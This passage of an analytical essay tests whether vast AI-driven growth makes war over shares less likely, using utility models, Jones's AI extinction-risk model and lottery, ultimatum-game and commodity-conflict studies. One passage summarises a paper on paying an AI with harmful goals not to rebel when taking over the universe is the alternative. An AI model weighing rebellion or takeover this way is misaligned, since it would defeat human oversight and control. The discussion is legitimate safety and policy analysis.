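The footnote might also describe people whose utility is more curved than the logarithm. With a γ of 2, doubling an income of $100 million is worth a thousandth as much as doubling one of $100,000. That matches Drexler's intuition about windfalls, but the total still cancels if the fallback grows in proportion to it. For the total to matter with a proportional fallback, relative risk aversion must rise with wealth, as it would if people's wants could be fully satisfied. One such function is u(x) = 1 − e^(−x). With this function and a fallback of 5% of the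 total, the necessary chance of success rises from 63% when N is 1 to 99% when N is 10. This would support Drexler's conclusion without a fixed fallback, but it is a stronger assumption than the logarithm he uses to illustrate the argument.

### One large step or many small ones

The footnote also includes the condition that leaders face what amounts to a single decision about a very large expansion, and Drexler repeats this condition in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. It matters because the fallback is fixed.

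Suppose the total doubles ten times, to about a thousand times its original size. Before each doubling, one side can try to grab 90%. If it fails, it misses only that doubling, and afterward both sides' holdings grow at the same rate. With logarithmic utility, the side needs a 54% chance of success each time, far below the 92% it would need if the total grew a thousandfold in one step. If the total grew by 3.5% a year and a side that failed missed only one year's growth, a chance of about 6% would be enough.

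The total ends up equally large in all these cases. When growth comes in small steps, the fallback rises with it, so a side never risks more than the latest step. A very rich future therefore deters a grab only if failure would shut the side out of most of the growth, either because the growth comes suddenly or because the exclusion lasts.

### When failure would mean going back to today

If both sides have to cooperate to create the new wealth, a side that tries and fails to seize a larger share could be left with only what it has now. The two sides might need each other's factories, for example, or a peaceful world in which to build new ones. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* weighs the value of a larger share against the shared interest in achieving the expansion and the risk of losing it.

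But if a war would stop the expansion, victory might not bring the new wealth either. The winner would get 90% of today's total, or 0.9, while sharing would give it 0.5N. Sharing is better than even a certain victory once N passes 1.8. This is a much stronger reason for peace than diminishing marginal utility, and it holds even with linear utility. It applies only if the winner cannot restart the expansion after the war.

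Alternatively, the winner might take all the new wealth but be unable to conquer the loser's territory, perhaps because the loser has nuclear weapons. The 2024 article argues that strong defences could keep countries secure even if their resources were very unequal. Such defences could protect what a failed attacker already has, but they would also protect its intended victim. They might therefore do more to prevent a grab, by lowering its chance of success, than to encourage one by making failure less harmful.

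Guaranteeing each side what it has today is not enough to produce the strong effect in the table. Suppose each side is sure to keep its present 0.5, and they compete only for the new wealth. Sharing gives a side half of the new wealth, a successful attack gives it 90% and a failed one 5%. With logarithmic utility, the required chance of success rises from 60% when the total grows to 1.5 to 80% when it grows to 1,000. Further growth hardly raises it. The required chance rises towards 100% only if a failed attacker gets none of the growth.

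A defeated side might still share in the growth, because technology spreads and a defeated country can still trade. Slantchev mentions research in which defeated countries tend to recover within a generation, which suggests that the fallback often grows along with everyone else's wealth. Drexler's example of a party left with 10% of a thousandfold total also implies a growing fallback. If a failed grab left a side with that 10%, it would be 200 times as rich as it is now, and the chance of success needed to justify the grab would be 73% at every N.

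A failed attacker could also lose much of what it already has. If failure would leave it with 0.05, a tenth of its present holdings, the logarithmic threshold is already 80% when N is 1 and rises only to 94% when N is 1,000. The size of the future therefore affects the threshold more when a failed attacker loses only the growth than when it also loses most of what it has.

If failure would leave nothing, the total cancels out again, as it did for a war that might destroy everything. With linear utility, a side would need a 56% chance of success. With logarithmic utility, no chance short of certainty would be enough, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. That would rule out war in a poor world too. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible consequence of conflict, but it does not by itself give a rich world a reason for peace that a poor world lacks.

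### When waiting is also a gamble

The comparison so far assumes that a side that does not grab is certain to get half of the new total. In a preventive war, the declining side has no such assurance because of the commitment problem. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, though generally sympathetic to Drexler, lists the future concentration of economic power among the questions he leaves underexplored.

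Let r be the chance that waiting leaves the side with only the 0.5 it has today, which is also what it would have after a failed grab. With logarithmic utility, it should attack if its chance of success is greater than

(1 − r) ln N / ln(1.8N).

As N grows, this threshold approaches 1 − r instead of 100%. If r is 25%, the threshold rises from 31% when N is 1.5 to 69% when N is 1,000, but never exceeds 75%. A side with an 80% chance of success would therefore attack no matter how rich the future was. If waiting were safe, the same side would stop wanting to attack once it expected the total to grow more than about 10.5-fold.

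Waiting could also leave the side with less than it has today. The next table shows the chance of success the side needs when N is 1,000 and a failed grab returns it to 0.5.

| What can happen if the side waits | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets half of the total for certain | 56% | 92% | 99.96% |
| A 25% chance of ending with 0.5 | 42% | 69% | 75% |
| A 5% chance of ending with 0.05 | 53% | 86% | 50% |
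| A 25% chance of ending with 0.05 | 42% | 61% | Any chance is enough |

When waiting is safe, the most risk-averse side is the least willing to attack. If waiting carries a 5% chance of cutting its holdings to a tenth of their present level, it becomes more willing to attack than a side that values wealth linearly. If that chance is 25%, it would attack even if it were certain to fail, because failure would leave it with what it has now. Diminishing marginal utility gives a side more reason to avoid the worst outcome, so it makes attack less attractive only when waiting is the safer option.

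This also limits how far a richer future can ease the commitment problem. A side with logarithmic utility, a 60% chance of success and a fallback of 0.5 would settle for 4.5% of a thousandfold total if it trusted its rival completely. If it thought there was a 25% chance that the rival would break its promise and leave it with 0.5, it would need a promise of 20%. At a 40% chance, it would need 90%, and not far above that, even a promise of the whole total would be too little. A rising state with a vast future to divide can easily make a generous offer, but a modest one that its rival can believe may do more for peace.

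In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler partly accepts this limit. He writes that abundance affects the motive for conflict but does not provide security, and that lasting cooperation also requires effective defences and ways to verify that nobody is about to strike. He adds that no one can be confident of winning a race for AI. That is a reason to expect a low chance of success, but uncertainty about how the race will end also makes waiting riskier.

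### When the reward for peace does not grow

Growth can make even a very cautious side more willing to attack if its reward for keeping the peace stays fixed. Suppose a rising rival will leave the declining side its present 0.5 but keep all the new wealth. A successful attack would give the declining side 0.9N, and a failed one would leave it with 0.05. With logarithmic utility, it needs an 80% chance of success to justify attacking when N is 1, 44% when N is 10 and just under 24% when N is 1,000. Drexler uses the same utility function, but here a larger future strengthens the case for attack.

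Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses a similar choice in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). The paper examines whether people could pay an AI system with harmful goals not to rebel. The payment would be small, while a successful rebellion could win the system the whole universe. If the system's utility had no upper limit, a large enough prize would tempt it to rebel, however small its chance of success.

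Forethought therefore recommends training AI systems to have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a system's attitude to gaining or losing a given sum does not depend on its wealth, and that its utility levels off as its wealth grows. In the paper's main example, the system prefers a 51% chance of receiving $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Once the prize is large enough, making it larger has almost no effect, so the choice depends on whether payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

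Constant relative risk aversion can also set an upper limit on utility, but only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the declining side needs a 95% chance of success when N is 1 and about 90% when N is 1,000. The threshold never falls below 90%, so a side with an 85% chance of winning would keep a fixed 0.5 rather than attack, however much its rival stood to gain. With logarithmic utility, the same side would attack even if it expected the total to be slightly smaller than it is today, and a larger total would make attacking more attractive.

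## Satiation, survival and rank

Under constant relative risk aversion, a 10% loss feels the same to a rich person as to a poor one, but many wants do not work like that. People can have enough of some things, nobody can lose a fraction of their life the way they can lose a fraction of their savings, and some people care more about being ahead of a rival than about what they own.

### Wants that money can fully meet

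A want is satiable if resources can fully meet it. Under the function already used for such wants, u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the first unit of resources brings a side 63% of the way to the upper limit of 1, and the fifth adds only about 1 percentage point.

Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning a war. It would have 63% of the total if it won and 7% if it lost, and it expects 35% of the total from peace. With linear utility, it attacks at every V. The next table shows its utility if its wants are satiable.

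| V | Peace | After winning | After losing | Average from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.467 | 0.068 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.716 | 0.131 | 0.482 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.998 | 0.503 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.9996 |

The side attacks if V is below about 1.45 and waits if V is higher. When V is 10, peace already gives the side 97% of everything it could want. Victory would add less than 3 percentage points, while defeat would take away 47.

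When V is 100, the side still prefers peace, but only slightly, because even 7% of the total meets nearly all its wants. The loss from a failed war stays large only if the loser's holdings do not grow with the total. If defeat left the side with 0.5 however large V was, losing would reduce its utility by 0.61 when V is 100, and winning would add almost nothing.

A ceiling on utility is not enough to make the total matter. Constant relative risk aversion with a γ of 2 has a ceiling, but the total cancels because utility falls short of the ceiling by 1/x. A tenfold increase in V therefore cuts the shortfall to a tenth after victory, after defeat and under peace. With the exponential function, raising V from 1 to 10 cuts the shortfall under peace from 0.70 to 0.03, but after a defeat only from 0.93 to 0.50. The total matters here because the larger share gets close to the ceiling much sooner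 than the smaller one.

### How little might be enough

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that AI far more capable than people could make the world so rich that a small fraction of its income would satisfy many values almost completely. In one example, 5% of world GDP pays everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. This would require world GDP to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. GDP per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about two centuries at that pace. But they cite the economist Robin Hanson's view that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence.

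If two states each had half the world's people and wanted only to pay them this income, each would need 2.5% of the total. A declining state could then accept a very small peace share if it were sure of getting it.

Growth may also make a small share easier to rely on. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it makes little difference whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its GDP in foreign aid or nothing. For an extremely rich state, 0.1% might be enough to give everyone in the world an excellent life. In such a world, the most important thing is that the powerful are at least slightly generous, which Bostrom and colleagues call "epsilon-magnanimity".

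Suppose a rising state ends up controlling everything. Its own wants are satiable, and it cares a thousandth as much about meeting the same wants in its former rival. If V is below about 6.9, it keeps everything. If V is 10, it gives away about 1.5. If V is 100, it gives away about 46.5, because it has almost no use for that share itself. It shares without a treaty, so the commitment problem largely disappears.

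That result requires the rising state to care at least a little about its rival and not to want it poor or obedient. Getting richer does not make a state kinder to a neighbour it wants to humiliate. Bostrom and colleagues likewise limit their argument to values that nobody directly opposes and that lose out only because resources are scarce.

### When defeat could mean death

In most economic questions, adding the same constant to the utility of every option changes nothing. It does matter if one of the outcomes is death, because only the living receive the constant. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, therefore write the utility of a year of life with consumption c as

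u(c) = b + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

and set the utility of being dead at zero. The constant b represents the value of being alive. They use this function to explain why health care rose from 5.2% of American spending in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. As people get richer, a third car adds less to their lives than the second did, but an extra year of life does not lose its value in the same way.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) chooses b to match what Americans pay to avoid risks to their lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, or roughly six times average consumption. If today's average consumption is set to 1 and γ is 2, then u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

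Suppose a war would double people's consumption if they survived it. The highest risk of death they should accept is 1 − u(c)/u(2c).

| Consumption now | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 (logarithmic) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 20% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 26% | 6.1% | 0.07% |

If γ is greater than 1, richer people accept much less risk. Their utility is close to its ceiling of b, so doubling their consumption adds little, but they would still lose nearly all of b by dying. With logarithmic utility, the risk people accept falls only slowly as they get richer. If γ is less than 1, the accepted risk rises, because the gains from consumption eventually outgrow the fixed value of being alive.

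Jones uses the model to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth from AI. In his simplest case, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility (a γ of 1), society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start running the AI in either case.

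This caution persists even when the possible gains are unlimited. In a more detailed version of the model, a society with a γ of 2 accepts a risk of up to 4.9% to grow at 10% a year, and up to 7.1% for infinite consumption. By the same reasoning, people with these preferences would not accept a 10% chance of dying to win a war, whatever victory brought them.

The number of people does not affect the result of Jones's simple model, because each extra person gains from growth and is also at risk. So for people who value the future in this way, a future with ten times as many people, all living as well as people do today, gives no new reason for peace or war. Extra wealth per person, however, makes them more cautious.

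Jones notes that poorer people should accept larger gambles. With a γ of 2, someone with half of today's average American consumption would accept a 17% risk of death to double it. But the formula becomes unreliable at lower levels of consumption. At a seventh of the average, or about $5,700 a year, it gives life a value of zero, though many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. The formula is therefore better evidence about how rich societies change as they get richer than about how willing a poor country is to fight.

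### When waiting could be fatal

A declining side may fear that its rival will one day destroy it. Let x be the chance that its people die in a war now, and y the chance that they die later if they wait. The side attacks if

(1 − x) × (average utility of surviving a war) > (1 − y) × (utility of surviving in peace).

When γ is greater than 1 and everyone who survives is rich, both utilities are close to b. The side then attacks if x is less than y, almost regardless of what happens to its wealth.

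Suppose γ is 2, waiting carries a 10% chance of destruction, and attacking now carries an 8% chance of destruction and would halve the survivors' consumption. At today's level of consumption, attacking is worth 4.6 and waiting 5.4, so the side waits. If consumption in peace is ten times as high, attacking is worth 6.26 and waiting 6.21, so it attacks. It starts to prefer attacking when consumption in peace passes about 6.7 times today's level. The same constant that makes rich people unwilling to risk their lives for more wealth also makes them willing to give up half their wealth to raise their chance of survival from 90% to 92%.

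With logarithmic utility, this side would attack only if consumption grew by a factor of more than 100 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on γ, as Jones's results do.

Jones finds a similar effect when AI also saves lives. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, a society with a γ of 2 should accept an extinction risk of 29% instead of 4.9%. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they do not lose value as people get richer. Removing a rival is the same kind of benefit for a government that expects that rival to destroy it.

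But a rich side should also pay more for peaceful ways to survive. To remove a 1% chance of being destroyed, people with a γ of 2 would give up about 6% of their consumption at today's level, 41% if they were ten times as rich and 87% if they were a hundred times as rich. Suppose the side that switched to attacking could instead spend a third of its wealth on defences and inspections that cut the risk of waiting from 10% to 5%. At ten times today's consumption, doing so would be worth 6.51 to it, more than attacking. Wealth makes the safest option more attractive, but war is the safest option only if nothing else removes the danger equally well.

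### Caring about who is ahead

Some leaders may care only about how their state compares with its rival. If a side wants only the largest possible share of what the two of them hold, it attacks when

pg + (1 − p)(1 − g) > s.

V and the destroyed fraction, d, have both dropped out. A side that expects 58% of whatever survives a war prefers war to a peace that gives it 45%, even if the war destroys 99% of everything. If its rival has the same aim, they can agree only on a split of exactly 58% to 42%. The destruction war causes normally leaves a range of bargains that both sides prefer to fighting. Here neither side cares about the destruction, so there is no such range, and growth cannot create one.

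Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how far states think like this. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco defended the realist position that states avoid cooperating if they expect their partners to gain more. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes Grieco's formula for a state's utility, which is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which the other state's payoff exceeds its own. If a state would gain 25, its partner would gain 60 and k is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. If both payoffs are ten times larger, its utility is 5, which has the same sign, so the total cancels here too.

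Envy of this kind can still cause a war. Suppose one side expects 40.6% of V from attacking and 45% from waiting, while its rival expects 29.4% from war and 55% from peace. At every V, the first side waits if it has no envy and attacks if k is above about 0.21, because war would hurt the rival far more than the attacker.

Lieshout objects that a state will let a partner get ahead if the alternative is worse. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join with an ally even if the ally gains far more from the alliance. The objection also applies to a preventive war that might destroy both sides, because a destroyed state gains nothing from being ahead.

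Other states can make destruction matter again. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that concern for relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more states. In the example with a peace share of 45%, a side that cares about its share of world wealth attacks if there are no bystanders. If bystanders hold more than about twice as much wealth as the two rivals together, it waits, because war would leave both rivals further behind everyone else. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that Snidal's conclusion depends on inaccurate assumptions.

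Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' worry about being overtaken to the constraints they face, instead of assuming that they value rank for its own sake. A state that wants only wealth may still object to its rival's gains if the rival could turn them into weapons. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) also treats concern about relative gains as something to explain, not a cause of its own. It adds that any division of a disputed good is relative, because more for one side means less for the other.

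Whether growth can help depends on why leaders fear falling behind. If they expect to lose their wealth or their lives, anything that affects the peace share or the risk of destruction also affects their fear. If they value rank itself, growth won't satisfy them. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler suggests that abundance can soften rivalry over status, since everyone can live well even if some are far richer, but he thinks the desire for power over others would remain a problem.

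Most leaders probably want both wealth and rank, and growth can change which of the two determines whether they attack. Suppose the side with a peace share of 35% has satiable wants, but also gets 0.1 times its share of the two sides' wealth as extra utility. It attacks if V is below about 2, waits if V is between 2 and 41, and attacks if V is above 41. In the middle range, it has too much to lose from defeat. Above 41, even the loser can meet its material wants, so its weak desire for rank is the only remaining reason to fight. If defeat would leave it with a fixed 0.5 however large V is, it would keep waiting above 41 too.

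### Aims without an upper limit

Some people want as much as possible of something, such as happy lives or followers of their religion. Doubling their resources may double what they achieve, however much they already have. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that advanced spacecraft could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, enough to support about 10^35 human lives. A person who wants as many good lives as possible has a use for all of those stars.

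If a side's aim is unlimited, its utility is close to linear, so the total cancels again, whether V covers one planet or a galaxy. Growth will never satisfy such a side, but an unlimited aim does not by itself make it aggressive, because a war that destroys part of the future also destroys part of what the side wants.

Wealth from distant stars can affect a decision today only if the people making it are patient, since most of that wealth would take a very long time to arrive. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that patience may become more common if people expect technology to extend their lives, or if stable institutions let them influence the distant future more reliably.

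Even a slight attachment to an unlimited aim can decide whether a side attacks if the world is rich enough. If the side with satiable wants and a peace share of 35% also gains 0.001 in utility from each unit of resources, it waits when V is 10 but attacks when V is above about 67. Its ordinary wants no longer give it a reason to prefer either option, while the unlimited aim matters more as V grows.

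### When only one side can have enough

Suppose the side considering an attack has an unlimited aim, and its rival has satiable wants. The attacker expects 40.6% from war, so it must get at least that much from a settlement. Its rival would accept any share above 26% instead of fighting if V is 1, above 12% if V is 10, and above 7.5% if V is 100. Growth widens the range of possible bargains because the satiable side needs a smaller share of the total, while the other side can use everything that is left.

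Such a bargain is easier to trust when the rising side is the satiable one. A satiable state that already has 60 out of 100 gains practically nothing by seizing the other 40, so the prospect of even small losses from fighting will keep it to its promise. For a state with unlimited aims, seizing the 40 would add two thirds to the value of what it already has. A declining side therefore has more to fear from a rival with unlimited aims, and it may attack to secure the little it needs if waiting could leave it with nothing. It also has to judge what the rival really wants, and a rival with unlimited aims has good reason to pretend that it will soon be satisfied.

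### Whose wants decide

States do not want things in the way that people do, so the utility function in these calculations has to belong to whoever makes the decision. Other people may bear the consequences.

If citizens have satiable wants and their ruler values resources linearly, both prefer to attack when V is 1 and the peace share is 35%. When V is 10, the citizens would be much better off at peace, but the ruler still wants war. Growth doesn't change the bias of Jackson and Morelli's leaders, but a ruler whose wants differ from the citizens' can disagree with them more about war as the country gets richer.

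Rulers may also face less danger than their citizens. With a γ of 2 and ten times today's consumption, people would accept about a 0.7% risk of death to double their consumption. A ruler in a shelter who faces a 0.5% risk might therefore choose a war that exposes everyone else to a 5% risk. Citizens may also disagree with one another. If most of the new wealth goes to a few people, the rest have no more to lose than before, so growth doesn't make them more cautious.

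Most people's desire for power, like their desire for wealth, seems to be limited. Bostrom and colleagues think that most would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, not even their own. People who seek the highest offices may be less cautious. Citizens can restrain such leaders if the leaders depend on their support, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without it. What a few leaders want would then have more influence on a decision about war, even if everyone else was satisfied.

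## What experiments and conflict data show

Economists have tested some of the assumptions in these calculations by paying people real money and changing the amount at stake. Others have studied how changes in the price of coffee or oil affect armed conflict. Most of this research concerns individuals or civil wars, so it is more direct evidence about how people treat larger stakes than about why a great power would attack a rival.

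### Multiplying a gamble by ninety

Under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying every prize in a gamble by the same number should not change anyone's choice. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this with 212 people, mostly students, at three American universities. Each person made ten choices between a safe lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries gave the same chance of the higher prize, rising from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one.

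The experimenters then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. The table shows the average number of times each person chose the safe lottery in ten choices.

| Scale | Safe lottery pays | Risky lottery pays | Safe choices, real money | Safe choices, imaginary money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 or $1.60 | $3.85 or $0.10 | 5.2 | |
| 20 | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
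| 90 | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

People became more cautious as the real prizes grew. Of the 150 who played for 20 times the original amounts, 84 made more safe choices than before and 20 made fewer. At the highest stakes, six of 18 people refused the risky lottery if there was any chance it would leave them with $9. But when the prizes were imaginary, making them larger barely changed people's choices. People seem to underestimate how careful they would be with a large sum, which is a reason to distrust surveys and war games about great wealth in the distant future.

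Everyone in the original experiment had played for small prizes before playing for large ones, so practice might have made them more cautious. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested this in a comment also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Of their 178 subjects, 123 played for the original prizes and then for prizes ten times as large, while the other 55 played only for the larger prizes. The average degree of relative risk aversion, γ, was 0.37 for the original prizes. For the larger prizes, it was 0.74 among people who had played for the original prizes first and 0.57 among those who had not. A little over half of the apparent effect therefore came from the size of the prizes.

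In a reply published the same year, Holt and Laury reported testing 216 new students, most of whom saw only one set of prizes. Those who played for the original prizes made 5.7 safe choices on average, and those who played for 20 times as much made 6.7. With imaginary money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. Both research teams agree that larger real stakes make people more cautious, but they disagree about how much.

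An effect as large as the one Harrison and colleagues found could change a close decision about war. For the side with a 60% chance of ending up with 63% of the total and a 40% chance of ending up with 7%, attacking is worth as much as a guaranteed 36% if γ is 0.37, and a guaranteed 33% if γ is 0.57. If that side expects 35% from peace, a tenfold increase in the stakes would change its choice from attacking to waiting. If it expects 30% or 40%, the increase would make no difference.

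That example assumes that peace is safe. If waiting carries the worse risk, greater caution could instead push the side towards war.

### What the lottery experiment left unchanged

Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes, but not the money that people already had. Under constant relative risk aversion, larger prizes leave choices unchanged only if people's own money grows by the same factor. Someone with logarithmic utility, whose relative risk aversion is constant, and who counts $20 of their own money along with any prize would choose the safe lottery four times at the original prizes, six times when the prizes are 20 times as large, and seven times when they are 90 times as large. That is close to what people did in the experiment.

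The results therefore have two possible explanations. People may become more averse to percentage losses as they get richer, or they may have constant relative risk aversion and compare growing prizes with a sum that stays fixed. That fixed sum resembles the fixed fallback that makes the size of the prize matter in a decision about war. If prizes, existing wealth and the fallback all grew tenfold, people would become more cautious under the first explanation, but their caution would not change under the second.

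Extending the results far beyond a few hundred dollars would also be a mistake. Holt and Laury fitted their data with a formula in which relative risk aversion rises with the size of the prize. It gives a γ of about 0.3 for a prize of $2, 0.6 for $40 and 1.2 for $180. For $1 million, it gives more than 500, which is absurd, since a γ of 2 can already imply extreme caution. The formula fits the experiment well, but it cannot be used to predict how a government would treat a gamble over trillions.

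### Turning down an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A player who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but real players often turn down small shares. The game therefore tests whether people will destroy wealth to avoid a division they resent.

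The theory allows for two kinds of resentment, one that grows with the total and one that stays fixed. Suppose a player is offered 20% of the total and, as in Grieco's formula, subtracts k times the gap between the two shares from the value of their own share. The player then rejects the offer whenever k is above one third, whatever the total. If punishing an unfair proposer is instead worth a fixed $5 to the player, they reject $4 out of $20 but accept $40 out of $200, so only this second kind of player becomes easier to satisfy as the total grows.

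*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested this over a wider range of stakes than any earlier study. In eight Indian villages, 458 people played the game with sums ranging from 20 rupees, less than two hours' pay, to 20,000 rupees, most of a year's pay. Because players seldom make very low offers, the instructions explained to proposers why a responder who wanted money should accept one. Most proposers then offered less than 30% of the sum.

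Responders rejected low offers less often as the stakes rose. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) reports rejection rates of 46%, 36%, 20% and zero at the four stakes in one version of the experiment. Proposers also offered smaller shares when more money was at stake. However, the sample at the highest stake was small. Responders rejected one of 24 offers, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog post about the experiment. Even if the true rejection rate were 15%, 24 offers would produce at most one rejection about one time in ten.

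Other experiments show a similar but weaker effect. In a Slovak study that Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe, Slonim and Roth made the stakes 25 times larger. Responders rejected 25.6% of offers of less than half the sum at the lowest stakes and 13.6% at the highest, though the difference appeared only as they gained experience. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that responders rejected fewer offers when the sum was larger.

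Proposers seem to respond much less. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. Raising the stakes had almost no effect on the share that proposers offered in ultimatum games (0.02 standard deviations). In the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer, proposers gave slightly smaller shares when the stakes were higher, by 0.14 standard deviations. Larney and colleagues suggest that two motives offset each other in the ultimatum game, because when the sum is larger, proposers give up more money by making a fair offer but also lose more if their offer is rejected.

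This finding is consistent with the Indian result because the meta-analysis covers offers, not rejections. Together, the studies suggest that as the total grows, the weaker side becomes more willing to accept a poor share, while the stronger side keeps offering about the same share. Both tendencies favour agreement.

A villager who refuses 4,000 rupees out of 20,000 is certain to get nothing, while a state that refuses a poor settlement has a chance of winning. The game therefore tests how much people will pay to avoid humiliation, but not how they weigh a good chance of victory. It also does not show how people behave when they are already so rich that more money hardly matters, since a year's income means a great deal to a villager.

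Poker tournaments come closer to a choice between fighting and settling, because the last few players in an online tournament can agree to divide the prize money instead of playing on. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report that the economists Goldreich and Pomorski studied 1,246 tournaments with an average prize pool of about $80,000. Players agreed on a division in 31% of them, and discussed a proposal without agreeing in another 34%. The size of the prize pool had only a very small effect on whether players made proposals or reached agreement, and no significant effect in tournaments with pools under $100,000. This is roughly what cancellation predicts, since a larger pool raises the value of winning, losing and settling together. But playing on destroys none of the prize, so players who failed to agree gave up much less than states that go to war.

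### Fighting now to save on arms later

A future can also be more valuable because it lasts longer. In McBride and Skaperdas's earlier models of armed peace, this makes war more likely, because a decisive victory spares the winner the cost of arming for all the years that follow. They tested that prediction in a laboratory in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014).

Suppose two equal sides each spend 10 a round on arms, and a fight would destroy 20 but eliminate the loser. If the game has only one round, fighting destroys 20 and saves nothing. If each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, the two sides can expect three more rounds on average. A fight then destroys 20 but saves 60 in future arms spending, so both sides do better by fighting. If the chance of another round is 25%, a fight saves less than 7, and both do better by settling.

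Subjects in the experiment faced a similar choice between a certain payoff from settling and the uncertain result of a fight. The experimenters fixed the cost of arms and varied the chance that the game would continue. Subjects chose to fight more often when they could expect more rounds, and the difference was clearest against a game that was sure to end after one round.

McBride and Skaperdas cite an experiment by Dal Bó (2005) in which a longer future instead helped people cooperate. But in that experiment a cheated player could retaliate in later rounds, which a player eliminated by a fight cannot do.

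The experiment did not test McBride and Skaperdas's other prediction, that higher output favours peace when the cost of arms stays fixed. If that prediction is right, higher output each year can favour peace even though a longer future can favour war.

The result may also depend on how destructive the weapons are. *The Costs of Conflict* presents a rival model in which fights between more heavily armed sides destroy more, which makes cooperation more likely. That assumption seems realistic for great powers, whose largest weapons could destroy much of what they would be fighting over.

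Neither side in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment was in decline, so the experiment did not test preventive war in the narrow sense. They note that an earlier laboratory test of Fearon's argument about declining power also found more conflict when the future was longer. In that test, the cause was the limit on how much one side could pay the other to keep the peace.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

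Researchers can use changes in world prices to test whether the prize and the cost of fighting offset each other in real conflicts. Most producers of coffee or oil are too small to affect the world price, so when it changes, they gain or lose income for reasons other than local fighting.

The predicted effect of a boom on violence depends on whether it raises wages or seizable revenue more. If both rise in the same proportion, violence should not change. Higher prices for goods that need many workers should reduce violence, while higher prices for goods that bring in revenue with few workers should increase it.

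*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) reports this pattern in Colombia. Coffee growing employs many people, and when coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages dropped and violence rose more in municipalities that grew more coffee. Oil employs few people but brings in revenue that armed groups can steal or extort. When oil prices rose, both municipal revenue and violence increased more in the oil region. Dube and Vargas found the same contrast among six other Colombian commodities. A strength of the study is that all the places it compares had the same national government and the same civil war. For the same reason, its results concern the intensity of a war already under way, not the decision to start one.

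### Do higher prices prevent new civil wars?

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin 2021) is a meta-analysis of 46 such natural experiments. On average, changes in commodity prices made conflict neither more nor less likely, but higher prices for farm products reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it. The zero average therefore does not mean that the effects of having a larger prize to win and more to lose by fighting cancelled out in each place.

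Ciccone (2025) reports in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* that the meta-analysis found more conflict when prices rose for minerals dug by hand, but no effect for minerals from commercial mines. Digging by hand employs many workers, which should discourage fighting, but armed groups can easily seize what the workers dig up, and this seems to matter more. Ciccone also cites a study of oil in 132 countries, in which rising prices made conflicts worse where the oil was onshore and milder where it was offshore. Offshore oil enriches a government but gives rebels little they can capture.

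Researchers have found it harder to establish whether prices affect the start of full civil wars. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) found no effect of export prices on new conflicts in developing countries, even when price changes were large and the countries were already at high risk. It did find that rising prices made existing wars shorter and less deadly. This counts against the idea that richer states attract more attempts to capture them, and it may mean that governments used the extra revenue to fight rebels more effectively.

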